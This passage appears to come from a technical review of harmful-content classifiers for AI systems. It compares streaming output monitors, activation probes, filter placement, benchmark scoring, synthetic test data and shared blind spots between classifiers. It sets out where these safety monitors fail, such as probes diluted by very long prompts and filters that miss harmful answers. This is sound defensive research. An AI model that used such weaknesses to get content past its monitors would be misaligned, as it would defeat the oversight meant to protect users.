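The monitor stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and the detection rate fell from 0.99 to 0.91. The next table shows the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. The middle column is for a classifier trained on whole answers but made to judge each partial answer as if it were complete.

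| Base model | Whole answers | Partial answers, trained on whole ones | Partial answers, Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

Training on tokens recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on partial answers. At 7 billion parameters, the monitor seems to beat the whole-answer classifier, but mainly because that classifier did unusually badly. On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a user watching the text appear would typically have read about 75 words before it stopped.

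Some of this early detection may come from the prompt. In FineHarm, 68% of the answers to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with under 2% of the answers to harmless ones. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of harmful answers and wrongly stop 37.5% of harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter classifier in the middle column caught 98.4% and wrongly stopped 36.8%. The similarity could be a coincidence, but a classifier that had mostly learned to judge the request would produce similar results. The Streaming Content Monitor made far fewer false alarms, so it must rely on more than whether the prompt is harmful.

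It may also respond to writing style, because one uncensored model wrote about 40% of the harmful answers in the initial collection and none of the harmless ones. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first openly harmful token in 300 answers. The 7-billion-parameter monitor and a streaming version of Qwen3Guard both tended to stop before that token, which the paper attributes to reacting to keywords. However, stopping early is not a mistake if the answer is about to turn harmful. The test also contained no harmless answers, so it could not measure how often the classifiers stop those by mistake.

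In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness*, guard models trained only on whole answers kept about 85–95% of their score after reading a third of the answer. Checking at a few fixed points could therefore avoid many of the false alarms that build up over hundreds of tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) similarly checks each completed sentence and releases it only if it passes. It argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts, especially in long reasoning, where the evidence of harm builds up gradually.

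Other developers still check each token but try to improve the labels or what happens after a flag. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with one label per answer and gradually estimates where the harm begins. *PGuard* (2026) scores every token using the activations of the model writing the answer. An operator can then send only flagged content to a slower guard model that reasons about it, so a false alarm does not have to end the answer.

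### What probes can tell from the request

A probe that reads the request before the model replies would avoid the problem of unfinished answers. Google developed such probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses nine test sets. Four contain only harmless prompts and measure false positives: ordinary short requests, security questions that resemble attacks, long conversations about security, and coding requests padded with whole software projects. The other five contain only harmful prompts and measure missed detections. They include conversations that gradually turn harmful and requests buried in very long prompts.

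Google combined the errors into one score for choosing thresholds. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a question that resembled an attack. The table shows results for short and long prompts. The long prompts in the harmless set averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
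|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with rolling averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

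A linear probe that averages over all tokens fails on long prompts because a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only about 0.01% of a million-token prompt. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but still loses most of the harmful signal. The MultiMax probe uses the highest scores instead of an average. It catches nearly every long harmful prompt, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average is a good compromise. It also avoids the need to train on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive.

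The rolling-average probe still missed 26.3% of long conversations that turned harmful gradually, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower combined error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The team tested 38 monitors for detecting harm from the activations of 15 models. Nearly all were close to perfect on ordinary test data, so the team used 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The team then set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

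Latent Guard, a published monitor, caught 23% of the harmful requests when it read the activations at the end of the request. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught about 31%, slightly less than a simple classifier trained on the same texts. Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model, caught 39.5%.

Latent Guard caught 44% when it read the activations just before the reply, but its score at that point closely tracked whether that model was about to refuse. Of the 38 monitors, only those tied to the model's own decision detected harmful requests clearly better than the model's refusals did. Such a monitor offers little protection against a request that the model is fully willing to answer. The "missed" requests were also less dangerous than they sound. A check of 135 replies without a standard refusal phrase, all to harmful requests, found only 13 that gave harmful help.

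These results do not contradict Anthropic's. Mishra and colleagues used activations from before the model had written anything to detect harm in general, while Anthropic's probe uses activations throughout the answer to detect one kind of harm. Mishra and colleagues' results do suggest a limit to what a probe can add at the request stage. The activations at that point mostly indicate either whether the request is harmful, which a text classifier could also detect, or how the model is likely to reply.

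### Where to put the filter

Operators have to choose which texts to filter as well as which classifier to use. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park et al., 2026) tested Microsoft's content filter in different positions around GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and people judged the prompts and answers. A result is "useful" if a safe, relevant answer reaches the user, and that answer can be a refusal with an explanation.

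| What the filter checks | Harmful answers shown | Conversations blocked | Useful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 0 | 94.0% |
| Prompt only | 16 | 622 | 47.8% |
| Answer only | 30 | 120 | 85.7% |
| Prompt and answer | 12 | 651 | 45.8% |
| Answer only, with flagged answers rewritten | 30 | 3 | 95.0% |

At the same severity threshold, the filter stopped 30 of the 46 harmful answers when it checked prompts and only 16 when it checked answers. Checking prompts also meant blocking half of all conversations. People judged 581 of the 622 blocked prompts to be harmful, so by the usual measure the filter's precision was 93%. Yet only 30 of the 622 would have led to a harmful answer, because the models handled nearly all the others safely.

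The pattern was the same on 5,654 public prompts, with a different filter and labels supplied by language models. Checking prompts prevented 59 of 75 harmful answers and blocked 726 conversations, while checking answers prevented 40 and blocked 230. The best place for the filter therefore depends on how many harmful answers the operator will tolerate. Both filters were designed mainly for short, prompt-like text, so a filter built for answers might miss fewer harmful ones.

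The choice of what to filter matters less on real traffic. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 production inputs to compare filtering both prompts and answers with filtering answers alone. Dropping the prompt check led to about 52 fewer blocked conversations and about two more harmful answers, according to automatic labels that, for privacy reasons, nobody could verify.

Rewriting flagged answers recovered almost all the blocked conversations in the main test. People judged all 117 rewritten answers to be safe and relevant, but a separate review found that rewriting sometimes removed crisis helpline details from answers about self-harm. Rewriting cannot help with the 30 harmful answers that the filter never flagged.

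An answer filter is a weaker choice for an agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing text. The agent could delete a file or send an email before the filter checks its final message. It therefore needs a check on the request or on each action, even if that check blocks legitimate work more often.

### Comparing prompts, answers and exchanges directly

To settle the question, researchers would have to score the same exchanges from the prompt alone, from the answer alone and from both together. People should label separately whether the user sought harmful help and whether the model supplied it. Researchers could then credit a prompt-only classifier for recognising a harmful request that the model refused, without counting this as predicting a harmful answer.

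The researchers should train a separate version of each classifier for each format, since existing guard models were trained on more of some formats than others. They should compare detection rates at the same false-positive rate to remove the effect of the different mixes in *TRACE*. They should also draw safe and unsafe prompts from the same sources and have every model answer every prompt, so that some requests appear with both a harmful answer and a safe one. Those pairs would give the clearest measure of how much the answer helps classifiers detect harm.

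About 400 harmful exchanges would usually be enough to detect a difference between detection rates of 90% and 85%, if verdicts differed between the two formats on 13% of them. Researchers would need many more harmless exchanges, because at Anthropic's 0.1% refusal rate, 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms. They could also score the answers again after each tenth of their length to find out how early seeing them starts to help.

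## Can test scores be compared across the kinds of data?

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O, and HarmFormer has an F1 of 85% on web pages. These scores don't show that prompts are easier to classify than web pages, or that Qwen3Guard is the better classifier. They are different measures, and they come from tests with different harm taxonomies, text lengths, thresholds, shares of harmful examples and sources of labels. Any one of these differences could account for the gap of about ten points.

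### One classifier, many scores

The choice of harm categories alone can change a score substantially. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of the prompts in BELLS-O, which gives 11 categories equal weight. It caught an average of 92% on physical harm, harm to minors, cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, but 44% on manipulation, privacy and dishonesty. Waibl and colleagues wrote their own taxonomy partly because some existing ones had several entries for cyber attacks but combined assault, drug offences and harassment into one entry.

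Differences in text length also make scores harder to compare. The model that wrote some of the BELLS-O prompts was told to use 5 to 25 words, while the web documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered contain perhaps 900 words on average. BELLS-O leaves out long texts, code and harmful instruction documents, so a high score on its prompts is weak evidence that a classifier would find one dangerous paragraph on a long page.

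A classifier's test results can also change with the threshold for flagging a text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained a toxicity classifier based on BERT and tested it on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. At a threshold of 0.48, it caught 86 of the toxic texts and flagged 6 harmless ones. At 0.13, it caught all 100 but flagged 59 harmless ones. Researchers can instead measure performance across all thresholds, but this requires the classifier's score for each text. François and colleagues point out that some commercial services, including Microsoft's, return only a verdict.

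The share of harmful texts in a test set affects F1 even when everything else stays the same. The table shows this for a hypothetical classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, tested on 10,000 texts in each case.

| Share of harmful texts | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,600 | 100 | 98.7% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95.0% | 0.95 |
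| 15% | 1,425 | 425 | 77.0% | 0.85 |
| 3% | 285 | 485 | 37.0% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16.1% | 0.28 |

A classifier that catches 95% of harmful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.95 on an evenly split set of prompts and 0.85 on a set of web pages of which 15% were harmful, although it handles both equally well. Readers can recalculate F1 for a different harmful share if they have the detection rate and the false-positive rate, but not from F1 alone, because classifiers with different rates can have the same F1. On an evenly split set, for example, a classifier that catches 80% of harmful texts and flags 8% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.85, the same as one that catches 95% and flags 28%.

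### Tests written by models

Test sets can also contain clues unrelated to harm. In BELLS-O, the clue was apparently the style of the Mistral model that wrote the synthetic prompts. After the team reworded the prompts, ministral-3b's detection rate fell from about 97% to 94%.

Waibl and colleagues built a tool to reword the synthetic prompts. They had the uncensored Mistral model rephrase about 7,000 human-written prompts in three ways each, then trained an older, unrelated model to turn the rephrased versions back into the originals. They then ran the synthetic prompts through this second model. Before the rewording, four commercial detectors of AI-written text flagged samples of the synthetic prompts at 95–100%, but they scored the reworded prompts about the same as human writing. These checks don't show whether the rewording removed the clue completely or only weakened it.

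The problem is easy to create because developers usually need a model's help only with the harmful examples. None of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O came from the uncensored model, so a classifier that reacted to that model's style would catch more harmful prompts without raising more false alarms.

The same model wrote the harmful and harmless answers, so the answer set avoids that imbalance, but it has no human-written answers for comparison. Waibl and colleagues assume that rewording worked there as well. Ministral-3b has the highest detection rate on the answers and flags 6.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.7% of the harmless prompts. A leftover trace of Mistral's style could produce this pattern, but the larger Mistral Large 3 flags no harmless answers, so this explanation is far from certain. The rewording also removed some hedging from the harmful answers, which probably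 made them easier to classify.

Human reviewers may not be able to see such clues. In an exploratory experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise atomic weapons and then write an unrelated story about a boy on a bicycle. A fresh copy of the model compared this story with one written without the summary and picked this one as more threatening. The model picked the right story in all ten scenarios, but did no better than chance when the earlier subject was bananas. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and the effect was weaker in Sonnet 4.6.

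A test written by a model can thus partly measure how closely a classifier resembles the model that wrote it. This affects rankings more than average scores. In BELLS-O, a three-point drop was enough to end ministral-3b's clear lead. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a model unrelated to any of the tested classifiers to write both the harmful and harmless texts, and by reporting results on human-written texts separately. The same precautions apply to synthetic documents, including those on which Anthropic's prompted classifier did best before it failed as a pre-training filter.

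### Who decides the right answer

When a model supplies the labels, as one did for HarmFormer, the score measures agreement with that model. Suppose 300 of 10,000 documents are harmful, and a labelling model detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless documents. It would label 367 documents as harmful, 270 of them correctly. Judged against those labels, a perfect classifier would have an F1 of 0.81, while one that reproduced all the model's labels, including its mistakes, would score 1.

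If half of the documents were harmful, a perfect classifier would score 0.94 against labels with the same error rates. Wrong labels therefore lower scores more where harm is rare, so web documents will tend to look harder to classify than prompts even if the labelling model is equally good at both.

Disagreement between human annotators also limits test scores. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, but scoring one annotator's answers against the other's would give an F1 of only about 0.55. A classifier with an F1 of 0.55 on such sentences could therefore be as good as a human annotator.

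BELLS-O has the opposite problem, because it contains only clear cases. Waibl and colleagues also neither had independent judges label the texts nor measured agreement between judges. A score of 95% on texts chosen because their labels are obvious cannot be compared with 85% on texts that people disagree about, unless the researchers report how well people score on each set.

### Familiar examples

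Overlap between test sets and training data can change the ranking of classifiers as well as raise their scores. In BELLS-O, all 24 systems did better on the 420 harmful prompts from public datasets than on the 300 that the team wrote. PolyGuard-Qwen had the highest detection rate on the public prompts, 98.6%, but came ninth on the team's prompts, with 84.8%. Ministral-3b's rate fell by only 2.6 points, from 92.3% to 89.7%.

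This doesn't prove that PolyGuard-Qwen's developers trained it on the test prompts, because public prompts may be blunter or may only resemble its training data. Still, an operator who wants to know how a classifier will handle new requests should give more weight to the handwritten prompts. The BELLS-O datasets are now available to approved users, so the same doubt could apply to future scores on them.

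Test data can overlap with the material used to build a filter in different ways for each kind of data. O'Brien and colleagues took both the word list for their pre-training filter and much of the labelled test from the same collection of papers. A fine-tuning filter might be tested on published attacks that its developers had already studied. These overlaps could inflate scores by different amounts, and nobody has measured how much.

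### What zero errors can prove

As the first section noted, zero false alarms on 300 harmless texts still allow a true rate of about 1%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3 / n

Statisticians call this 95% upper limit the rule of three. Waibl and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula and get 1.3% for 300 texts. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a classifier would have to correctly classify all of about 3,000 harmless texts, or about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

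Waibl and colleagues ran the test five times, which shows that the verdicts are stable but adds no new texts. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 CBRN prompts, but by the same rule its true miss rate on prompts like those could be as high as 3%, or about 30 misses in 1,000 such requests.

Variations on the same text provide less information than the same number of independent texts. One BELLS-O collection contains 8,233 disguised harmful prompts, all built from ten requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this makes the variance of the detection rate about 53 times what it would be with independent prompts. The collection is therefore about as informative as 155 independent prompts.

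### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof could in principle cover cases that no test has tried. Kezins and colleagues attempted such a proof for three toxicity classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier converts a text into a list of activations, which its final layer turns into a score as a linear probe does.

The team collected the activations for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, rotated to fit as closely as possible. The box has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each activation. With weights wᵢ and constant b, the lowest total anywhere inside the box is

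z_min = Σ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b

Suppose a classifier has two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. If the first activation lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, which gives a score of 0.5. The classifier would flag every pair of activations in these ranges with a threshold of 0.4, but would miss at least one with a threshold of 0.6. The calculation is exact and takes very little computing power.

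Every box failed, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds the team tried. Dividing the toxic texts into groups and drawing a smaller box around each group didn't help. But a failure does not prove that any real text would get past the classifier, because a box can include combinations of activations that no text produces. The team also cannot convert a point in the box back into words.

They did find real misses by a simpler method. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A box fails if it contains even one such text, so ordinary testing would have revealed the same weakness. A perfect score on 100 texts guarantees little, since the Llama-based classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in the small test used to choose its threshold.

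The team also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution lay above the threshold.

| Classifier | Toxic texts caught, of 100 | Harmless texts flagged, of 100 | Share of fitted distribution above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 86 | 6 | 55% |

The last column describes the fitted distribution, so it is only as reliable as the fit. GPT-2 ranks first by this measure, although it was clearly the worst on actual texts. For the Llama-based classifier, the team had to assume that its activations vary independently, because estimating how they vary together would have required many more texts. At a lower threshold, BERT's share rises to 100%, but at that threshold it flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

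A box that passed would prove only that the final layer flags everything inside it. The rest of the model could still place toxic texts outside the box, and the classifier could still raise false alarms. The method also covers only the kind of harm in the examples, so these results provide no guarantee for weapons, privacy or self-harm. To compare prompts with web documents, researchers would need separate boxes for each and would still have to test whether new texts fall inside them.

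### Shared blind spots

Separate scores can also mislead when a developer uses the same classifier at several stages. François and colleagues warn that a classifier that misses some content in a live service will miss it during development too. If a developer cleans the training data with that classifier, the model learns from the harmful texts the classifier missed. The classifier is then likely to miss similar text when the model writes it, and using the classifier to search the service's logs would not reveal what it misses either.

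Suppose one filter screens training documents and another screens the model's answers, and each misses 10% of harmful texts. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If both use the same classifier and it makes the same mistakes on answers as on documents, together they still miss 10%. The combined miss rate of a real system probably lies in between, because documents and answers differ in form.

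François and colleagues suggest using a faster model, such as Llama Guard 1B, for the live service and a slower, more capable one, such as ShieldGemma 27B, for offline work like cleaning data. The BELLS-O results suggest that using a different model may help less than expected, because models can miss the same content. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and gpt-oss-120b both missed 33 of the same harmful prompts, when about four shared misses would be expected if their errors were independent.

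| Second system | Prompts it missed | Also missed by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 76 | 47 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 78 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73 | 33 |
| ministral-3b | 77 | 31 |

Qwen3Guard shared more misses with the other two guard models than with the two generalists, although those four models each missed about the same number. Guard models may have been trained on similar datasets, so a developer choosing a second classifier might do better with a generalist. Some shared misses could also be prompts that many policies would allow. This comparison covers only prompts, and nobody has published the same comparison for the pairing that matters here, a classifier that cleans documents and one that checks answers.

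### The missing measurements

Existing tests leave a different gap for each kind of data.

| Kind of data | What most tests use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Documents labelled by a model, or papers from a known collection | Detection rates on random web documents with expert labels |
| Prompts | Short, clear requests, mostly in English | False-positive rates on borderline requests, and detection over long conversations |
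| Fine-tuning data | Attacks assembled by researchers | The share of harmful files among real uploads, and how often providers reject harmless ones |
| Outputs | Extreme answers from uncensored models | Detection of partial or vague help from commercial models in normal use |

François and colleagues found similar gaps in 2025. Most filters they reviewed were for English-language chatbots, and most benchmarks used a fixed set of single messages. They also called for classifiers that judge an agent's whole sequence of actions, since steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. BELLS-O does not test agents or multi-turn conversations.

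### A common test

Researchers could fill many of these gaps with one test that used the same rules for all four kinds of data. They would start with one written policy on a harm that occurs in all of them, such as practical help with making illegal drugs. The policy would need to cover both texts that ask for such help and texts that give it. It should also have a separate label for dual-use texts, so that a chemistry lesson doesn't have to count as either harmful or harmless.

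The texts would come from random samples of web documents, live prompts, uploaded fine-tuning examples and model answers. At least two chemists would judge each selected text independently, without seeing any classifier's score. Their agreement on each kind of data would show how well a person can classify it. For fine-tuning examples, the labels would describe only the text's content. Testing whether training on the text makes a model less safe requires the separate experiment described earlier.

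The researchers would then set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of the harmless texts of each kind. This might take 60,000 random texts per kind, half to choose the threshold and half to check it. A classifier at exactly 0.1% would flag about 30 harmless texts in the second half, enough to place its true rate between roughly 0.07% and 0.14%. Nearly all of the texts would be harmless, so the chemists could read just those that a classifier flagged or was close to flagging. Systems that return only a verdict have no adjustable threshold, so the researchers would have to report their results at each system's existing false-positive rate.

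Random samples would contain too few harmful texts to measure detection well. The researchers could find more by searching where they are most likely to be and weighting the results to match natural frequencies, as with the pre-training samples discussed earlier. With 500 harmful texts from each kind of data, a detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, or somewhat more after weighting, which is precise enough to tell 95% from 85%. The natural frequencies would also let the researchers calculate precision for each kind of data.

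Even then, if a classifier did worse on web documents than on prompts, it would be unclear whether the cause was the documents' length, their format or the particular drugs they discussed. A smaller matched set could separate these causes. Chemists could choose 200 pieces of harmful information and have people write each one as a web passage, a request, a fine-tuning example and an answer, along with harmless versions on the same subjects. They could also place each web passage inside a long harmless page. If detection fell only in the long pages, length would be the cause.

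The false-positive rate also needs a common unit. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of 900-word documents means one false alarm per 900,000 words, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of 16-word prompts means one per 16,000. Researchers should report both the rate per text and the rate per million words, because operators care about interrupted conversations, while developers cleaning training data care about how much text is lost.

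Much of the data is private, so providers would probably have to run the classifiers on their own systems and publish only the counts, with outside experts allowed to check a sample of the labels. The researchers should keep the texts out of public datasets and replace some of them each year. Otherwise developers would train on them, and scores could rise simply because the classifiers had already seen the texts.
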